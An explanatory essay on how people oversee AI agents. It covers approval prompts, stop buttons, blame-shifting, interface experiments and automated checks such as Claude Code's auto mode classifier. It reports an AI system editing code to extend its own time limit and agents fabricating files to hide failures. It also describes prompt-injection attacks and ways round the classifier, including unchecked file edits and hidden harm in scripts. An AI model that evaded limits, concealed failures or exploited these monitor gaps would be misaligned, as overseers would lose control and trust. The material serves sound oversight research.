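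The lead researcher, Ryo, also described a kind of error that a closer look can miss. To classify a fly's leg movements, an agent may have to move data between two programming languages, Python and MATLAB. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so a careless transfer shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Ryo quickly checked whether the left and right legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. This could show that the agent had plotted the wrong data, but it would miss a one-frame shift because the legs would still alternate.

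Reading everything the agent did would be more thorough but much slower. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents were asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to produce an answer that names two cities. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes.

The laboratory team also debated how much of the method to specify in advance. Detailed instructions can steer an agent away from known mistakes, but writing them uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. They also make a success less informative for a team testing agents, because the instructions may already contain most of the solution.

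Passi and Singh don't report how often such errors occurred, and the researchers were deliberately looking for failures. But the cases show that someone who knows the subject well can have good reason to accept a flawed result, and that checking the final answer may not be enough when the method matters.

### Finding the error later

Even an audit log that nobody reads routinely can help someone to investigate an error later, compensate the person harmed and prevent a repeat.

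Somebody still has to know there is something to look for. Green raises this problem with laws that let people request a human review after an automated decision. The person harmed must know about the right and be able to use it, and a correction may come too late. If 100 people wrongly lose a benefit, ten request a review, and reviewers correct half of those ten decisions, 95 people are still without the money.

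A log that shows only who approved an action can also mislead an investigator, who may blame that person for missing something that never appeared on their screen.

### A stop button that people rarely press

Like a fire extinguisher, a stop button can be worth having even if nobody presses it for years, but only if it would work when someone needs it.

Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. In the systems they observed, builders put more effort into letting people intervene than into helping them understand what was happening. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

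The problem is worse when agents act quickly. If an agent acts every two seconds and a person takes 70 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, it takes 35 more actions before it stops. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that monitoring might not be effective for agents that work at such speed and scale. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if designers can specify in advance what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Both arguments are based on how agents work, not on measurements of how often attempts to stop them fail.

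An agent may also interfere with a limit that people have set. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. Passi and Singh report that when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

People can also make a situation worse by intervening without good information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The control room didn't display the reactor's water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. They thought the reactor had too much cooling water when it was losing water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

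These problems are reasons to test a stop button regularly and give people the information they need to use it. Even a stop button that works perfectly is not evidence that people catch routine errors.

### Letting machines check

Another defence is that machines can do the checking instead of people. This is the most promising of the five because it doesn't depend on people changing their habits. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

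A safety argument based on an automated monitor differs from one based on human oversight. It depends on how many errors the monitor catches, whether it has the same blind spots as the system it checks, and what happens after it raises an alert. A company that relies on a monitor should provide evidence about these things instead of pointing out that a person could have checked. Automated monitoring also doesn't by itself meet the requirement for oversight by natural persons in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

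Some decisions require judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that a machine can verify without judgement. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly by itself only if it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

### When unused oversight does harm

Oversight that people don't use may be worse than useless. Green argues that it gives officials false confidence in flawed systems and shifts responsibility to people who have little control over those systems.

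False confidence in human review can lead an agency to choose a worse system. Suppose that an agency's existing procedure makes 60 serious errors a year, and that an algorithm would make 100 without human review. Officials adopt the algorithm because they expect reviewers to catch 80 of these errors, leaving 20. If reviewers catch only 10, 90 remain, which is 30 more than under the old procedure.

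Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about errors and bias in the tool but still let judges consider its scores when sentencing, provided that they used their discretion and saw a list of the concerns. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

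Green considers this reasoning contradictory. If the score must not change any sentence, using it is pointless. If it may change some sentences, the court needed evidence that judges could recognise a bad score. Green cites studies in which judges often overrode such tools to detain people recommended for release. Judges in these studies also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so this kind of oversight can add errors instead of removing them.

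Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had less than five minutes to understand the problem, and some of their correct responses set off a warning. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on that model.

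Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her glancing down before the crash, and the local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. A preliminary report by federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's own automatic braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's software disabled it while driving the car.

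Green describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Both could have checked the match more thoroughly, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

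The same thing could happen to people who use AI agents. A user who approves nearly every prompt leaves a record of consent to nearly every action, whether or not the prompts contained enough information. Passi and Singh warn that users may become moral crumple zones, but their report describes no case of an agent user being wrongly blamed, so this part of the criticism is still a prediction for agents.

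### Replies to the criticism

Sometimes the overseer is at fault. Elish accepts that the operators' actions at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. A lawyer who cites an invented case usually had enough time and information to find out that it didn't exist, so the term "moral crumple zone" doesn't fit the lawyer's position.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person either. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed a computer fault, perhaps because investigators had traced the problem to the manufacturer before the accidents became public. Elish uses the case to show that moral crumple zones are not inevitable. Elish examines public perceptions of only a few famous accidents, so the paper can't show how often blame shifts or who is legally liable.

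A system with poor oversight may still be better than the alternative. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. In the agency example, if the old procedure had made 150 errors a year, the algorithm would have been an improvement even though reviewers caught only ten of its errors. The officials would have been right to choose it, even though they were wrong about the risk.

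Green's evidence may also understate how well people can use some oversight tools. Much of it concerns predictions that a judge can't check when making a decision, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a reader can check whether a source supports a claim. Green accepts that better design and training could help people oversee algorithms, but leaves open how much.

Green does not want to remove people and let algorithms run unchecked either. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that people can oversee it. The agency would test the oversight first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the oversight after adopting the algorithm.

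Requiring agencies to test human oversight before they adopt an algorithm would make them provide the evidence that the argument for oversight often lacks. But people tend to check more carefully in an experiment than at work, so an algorithm could pass the early tests and still get little scrutiny later. Agencies therefore also need to monitor oversight after adoption.

### When careless approvals become training data

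Careless oversight could also affect how future AI systems behave. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and approvals are easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour whatever persuades a tired person to click "yes".

Suppose an agent can present a flawed plan in detail, which exposes the flaw, or as a confident summary, which hides it. The figures below are invented.

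| Overseers | Approve the detailed plan | Approve the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 10% |
| Tired | 60% | 95% |

Training on approvals gives the summary no advantage when overseers carefully check the plan behind it, but strongly favours the summary when they are tired. Later users would then see more plans that are easy to approve and hard to question, which could make them less careful too.

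Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop, and the evidence for its steps varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers train models on human feedback | Common practice |
| Companies judge agents partly by users' behaviour, such as how often they disapprove | Mitchell and colleagues cite two company guides |
| Overseers approve requests without paying close attention | Experiments and surveys |
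| Developers reward agents for these careless approvals | Conjecture |
| Training makes plans more persuasive and harder to question | Conjecture, based partly on research into models that flatter users |
| The new plans make overseers less careful | Conjecture |

It would be more alarming if an agent learned which mistakes an overseer is unlikely to notice and limited its problems to those. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. This shows that agents can mislead people, but not that they have learned which checks a person tends to skip.

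Developers could weaken the loop even if users remained careless. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people oversee the agent. For example, developers could plant errors and exclude approvals from people who miss them. Developers are also increasingly using feedback from AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct models, but it could also reduce the influence of careless approvals.

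## Interfaces that get people to check

Designers can change tools that people neglect. Some changes aim to raise *u*, the chance that people use a check, and others aim to raise *d*, the chance that the check reveals an error. A change that raises one may not raise the other, and many of the tested designs take up users' time or annoy them.

### Showing the evidence without a click

The simplest change is to show evidence immediately instead of putting it behind a button. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tested this in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, using a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving puzzles with many constraints. The program gives students hints, along with up to six pages that explain how it chose each hint. Students originally had to click "Why am I delivered this hint?" to see the first page, but in the new version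 that page opened beside the hint.

Only seven of the 16 students with the original version clicked the button, and three of those seven read beyond the first page. With the new version, all but one of the 20 students looked at the first page for at least five seconds when it first appeared, and 14 opened more pages. Eye tracking showed that they spent an average of 34 seconds per hint on the explanations, compared with seven seconds in the other group.

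Of the nine students who never clicked the button, four said they saw no need for an explanation, three said they hadn't noticed the button, and two said they didn't want to be distracted from the puzzle. A bigger button would have helped only the three who hadn't noticed it.

Students with the new version also learned more. Between a test before the session and one after it, they gained 70% of the marks they could have gained, compared with 20% for the other group. That difference is large for such a small change to the screen, and the groups were small, so a repeat of the study might well find less. Bahel and colleagues recruited only students who scored low on conscientiousness and on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people like effortful thinking. Earlier research had found that students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to the explanations, so displaying them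 automatically may matter less for other people. The students were also trying to understand the hints and had no reason to look for errors in them.

Students looked at the first page for about 5 to 40 seconds with each of the first three hints, but for no more than about five seconds from the fourth onwards. This was partly sensible, because some of the text was the same each time. A second feature was a box that urged students to keep reading if they closed the explanations within 27 seconds, but seven of the ten who saw it dismissed it. Students also tended to rate the automatic explanations as more distracting and confusing, although these differences were not statistically significant.

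### Making an agent's work easier to review

People who look at the evidence may still miss the error, especially when the evidence is a long record of an agent's steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make such records easier to review in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

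In the first study, people using the existing design often missed problems. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained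 that the agent's process looked reasonable. A summary of the process can show that the agent visited sensible websites without showing that it misread one of them.

The researchers then built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are inferred from the averages in the paper.

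| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help participants catch any more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly because participants using the old interface had rejected two correct answers. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but there were so few of them that this could be chance. Most worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer felt surer of it with the new interface.

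The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so the interface displayed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also note that participants could open a browser and do the task themselves with either interface, which may have hidden some of the new one's benefit.

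### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision task so that people have to think before they settle on an answer. Doctors already used versions of it, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested what to replace and explained its suggestions.

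Some participants saw the advice and explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

The forcing designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and explanation at once. People still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People with a high need for cognition benefited more on average, so forcing seems to give the least help to the kind of people who ignored the explanations in the tutoring program.

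Putting the evidence behind a button, as the tutoring program did, makes people less likely to check. The button in this forcing design hides the AI's answer instead, so people have a chance to form their own view first.

People rarely have reason to do a long task themselves before seeing an agent's version, because the agent is meant to save them that work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested short questions about the AI's plan. The 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

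The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to participants' mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. This finding and the poor ratings in the meal experiment suggest that a company shouldn't choose an oversight design by asking users which one they like.

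*Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026) describes an online experiment in which people practised fraction arithmetic with a chatbot. It reports that feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking reduced how much of the work they left to the chatbot. Doing more of the work themselves may preserve the skill they need for checking, but it is not the same as checking the chatbot's answers.

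### Choosing when to ask

If an agent makes a mistake early in a long task, all its later work may be wasted, but stopping after every step wastes the user's time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical model for choosing when an agent should stop and ask.

They began by watching eight people supervise agents. Participants first looked at whether the result was right. If it wasn't, most went back through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The model adds up the time for each of these stages. Suppose that the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and that the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then:

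*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *F* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time the user needs to confirm the result, *P* is the chance that every step since *i* is right, and *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. The sum covers every step *m* that could be the first to go wrong, and *Q*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first. In that case the user spends *D*(*m*) finding the mistake and *F* explaining the correction, and the agent spends *R*(*m*) redoing steps *m* to *j*. *V*(*m* − 1) then accounts for further checks from the last correct step onwards. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best place for each check.

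For example, suppose that an agent puts four items in a shopping basket, one per step. The user needs 10 seconds to confirm the result and three seconds to inspect each step when looking for a mistake, and the agent needs 20 seconds to redo a step. The example leaves out *F*, because it doesn't affect which schedule is best. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, a check after two steps can turn out in three ways:

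- Both steps are right (64%), and the check costs 10 seconds.
- The first step is wrong (20%). Finding the mistake and redoing both steps adds 43 seconds.
- Only the second step is wrong (16%). Inspecting both steps and redoing the second adds 26 seconds.

The average is 10 + 0.2 × 43 + 0.16 × 26, or about 23 seconds. Redone steps can go wrong too and need another check, which raises the average to 32 seconds. A user who checks after the second and fourth steps therefore spends about 64 seconds. The table compares this with other schedules and with a more reliable agent.

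| When the user checks | Each step 80% reliable | Each step 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 73 seconds | 47 seconds |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 64 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Only at the end | 76 seconds | 24 seconds |

The extra check halfway through saves more time than it takes with the less reliable agent, but with the more reliable one it's quicker to check only at the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time when checks followed the model's schedule than when people checked only at the end (an average of 229 seconds, compared with 265). Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

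How much time the extra checks saved depended on where the mistake was. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every task in this comparison contained a mistake. By the accuracy figures the researchers used, about a third of such tasks would have none, and the extra checks would only slow those tasks down.

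The model's main limitation for oversight is that it schedules checks to save time, without accounting for harm. For a 16-step task in which each step is 99% reliable, it schedules a single check at the end. That is fine for a shopping basket, but it's too late if the agent has already sent a private email to the wrong person. The researchers suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. The model also assumes that users always recognise a mistake when they check, but the eight people in the first study failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

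### Describing the consequences of an action

A well-timed prompt is little use if it leaves out information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful user might say yes.

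The researchers designed a prompt that describes the consequence of the action. The user's original restriction appears word for word at the top, followed by the exact action and the file's history. The consequence appears just above the buttons: the attachment contains raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. Users can open the records behind this statement, but the prompt leaves them to decide whether the action breaks their rule.

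Eighty volunteers tested this prompt and three simpler ones, with 20 people using each. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
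| The same facts organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but that is uncertain. When it was organised this way, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than with the log, after adjustment, with a plausible range from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people did equally badly with both, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each format.

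The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description. That might be acceptable for a few important decisions a day, but few people would spend half a minute on each of dozens of routine commands. Participants in the study also had more reason to be suspicious than Anthropic's testers, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas each tester had seen just one dangerous command.

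The software must also work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their monitoring program identified 107 of 120 violations. A user who has learned to rely on the summary could easily approve one of the 13 it missed. When the researchers let the same program block suspicious actions by itself, with no prompt for anyone to read, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks.

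### Warnings that interrupt

Many products rely on general warnings, which take little effort to add. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of warning with 303 people, using agents that an attacker had manipulated to mislead their users. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent recommend the wrong candidate. Each participant did three tasks and did not know the study was about security.

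Some participants saw a single disclaimer at the start, some saw a small reminder beside every answer, and others got an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious and that they had to acknowledge. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 8.6% of those who saw the disclaimer answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20% of those who saw the reminder and only 25% of those who got the alert.

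The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Noticed a problem with the disclaimer | Noticed a problem with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 10% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | 8% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of checking. A person can quickly look over a letter or a search result, but checking a travel plan means comparing prices and routes. If they are right, a good warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check. Their explanation is plausible, but the attacks also differed between tasks, so some may have been harder to spot.

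The paper also reports the group sizes inconsistently, as 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the second set is right, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the 50% in the table means about ten people.

Warnings can even reassure people who miss the problem. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Citations also seem to reassure readers who don't open them.

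### Letting people set rules in advance

Letting people make decisions once, before the agent starts work, backfired when Yan tested it in the experiment with the imaginary assistant. The idea seems sensible if people answer prompts badly, because it lets them decide calmly.

All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day. The 34 people described earlier decided on all 18 actions themselves. For another 44, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that the user had not requested. The remaining 35 first set a rule ("Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

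| | Approved case by case | AI model screened first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who decided case by case, with a margin of error of 12 points. They also blocked fewer than the group with the AI model, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

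The rules left most decisions to prompts. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 unrequested actions in total. Their "Never" rules blocked 31 and their automatic rules allowed 15. The other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, which made up about 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

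If these participants had approved prompts at the same rate as the case-by-case group, they would have blocked about 61% of the unrequested actions, about the same share as that group. Their weaker protection therefore came almost entirely from how they answered the prompts rather than from the actions their rules allowed automatically.

Part of the difference may arise because the most cautious people chose "Never", which left more permissive people to answer the prompts, but this can't explain all of it. For spending money, 31 of the 35 participants chose "Ask me first", and 19 of those 31 then approved an airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. Even if the other four participants would all have refused it, 54% of the group approved the pass, compared with 32% of the people who decided case by case.

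The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Approval fatigue is an unlikely reason, because they answered fewer prompts than the case-by-case group. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risks, so the prompts seemed like a formality. They also contradicted answers they had given before the task to questions about similar actions, approving 24 of the 56 prompts that concerned something they had said the assistant should never do.

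Choosing "Ask me first" was often reasonable. A "Never" rule for deletion would stop the assistant from removing a junk email that the user wanted gone, and participants' "Never" rules did block 11 actions that were part of the assigned task. But the assistant never needed private information that day, so "Never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without blocking any assigned work. Participants couldn't know this in advance. Twenty-three of the 35 chose "Ask me first" for private information, and they approved 32 of the 46 resulting requests.

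People who set rules felt about as much in control as the other groups, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed the problem. The rules also did not clearly save time. People who set them spent an average of 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for the case-by-case group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment covered one simulated day, with no real money or private messages at risk. Some of the participants who set rules joined after Yan stopped assigning people to groups at random. The result was similar among those who joined before then, but only 16 of them had set rules.

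Yan suggests telling people how many prompts they would probably still get under each rule. The software could also use their past answers to propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. For actions that can be undone, the assistant could count down for a few seconds and then go ahead unless the user cancels. Yan hasn't tested these ideas, and a countdown would protect only users who are watching.

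## Checks that run without waiting for the overseer

The people in Yan's experiment still had to answer prompts after setting rules in advance. A default check runs unless someone prevents it, so the overseer doesn't have to start it. Some default checks use a machine to inspect an agent's work. Others test whether the people who inspect that work would notice an error.

### How auto mode reviews an action

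Claude Code's auto mode takes each action through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic describes in its documentation:

1. The software compares the action with the user's own rules, which can allow it, block it or require a prompt. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one that covers every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the later steps.
2. Claude can read files and edit most files in the project folder without further review.
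3. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks it.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decisions, and removes the contents of files and web pages because these may contain hidden malicious instructions.

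For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of the code). If the agent tries to delete them from the team's shared server, the classifier should stop it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

By default, the classifier also blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems, and merging code that no human has approved. Users can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific instructions. For example, writing "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) has no effect unless the user also names the branch. Sending secrets outside the organisation is one of the actions the classifier should never approve, so someone who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

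After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code shows the user approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier fails to give a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

### The record so far

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

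Part of that miss rate came from reducing interruptions. A quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second pass rechecked the blocked actions, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

Anthropic had run an experiment with paid testers, and later also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

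Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use. The way sessions are flagged could also cause the gap between the two figures. In the invented example below, both modes are equally dangerous, and the safety system flags every harmful session and some harmless ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 20 | 20 |
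| Sessions flagged | 317 | 833 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if auto mode sessions ran longer and gave the system more to flag. The bias could also understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, which would help to settle the question. Users also chose their own mode, and the comparison included only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The results are encouraging but much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

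Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, shared and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters most, because Anthropic could have fitted the classifier to the ones it knew about.

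A further test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence that auto mode stops attacks. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

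Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the result. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published it, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that the attack can succeed.

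### What outside researchers found

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a computing cluster that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted (81%) and blocked 20% of the safe ones.

In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent had edited a file directly, so the classifier never checked the action. Auto mode might block a command to cancel a colleague's job but allow the agent to delete the same job from a file that lists all jobs. Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder because users can review and undo them later. That makes sense for ordinary code but not for a file that controls a running system. Most edits in the project folder are still exempt, according to the current documentation.

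The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did check (70%). Ji and colleagues made the task hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they used an older model, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work. But their results show that auto mode is weakest when the user's request is vague, which is also when the agent is most likely to guess wrong.

A classifier that reads only the command can miss harm hidden in the scripts that the command runs, as people do when they answer approval prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container and records what it changed. An AI model compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

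They tested it on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark and 102 tasks of their own. In each of the 102, an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| Reviewer inside Claude Code | Existing tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
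| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Both rows used the same agent and reviewing model, so the difference probably comes from showing the reviewer what the command did. However, that model came from OpenAI, so the table can't show how well auto mode performs with the model Anthropic supplies. Wu, Chen and colleagues also designed the hidden-harm tasks around the problem Caper solves. An attacker could write a program that recognises the isolated container and does nothing harmful until it runs outside it.

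### Similar systems elsewhere

OpenAI's Codex relies more on restricting what the agent can reach. The agent works inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, and needs approval only to act outside it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review* mode, a separate agent answers these requests instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 of which stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would have had to answer all 720 requests without Auto-review.

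Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands it shouldn't have. The reviewer also never sees harm that an agent does inside the sandbox.

OpenAI also has a model review every code change proposed within the company. OpenAI accepted that this reviewer would miss somewhat more problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. People can also switch off a check that runs by default if it annoys them enough.

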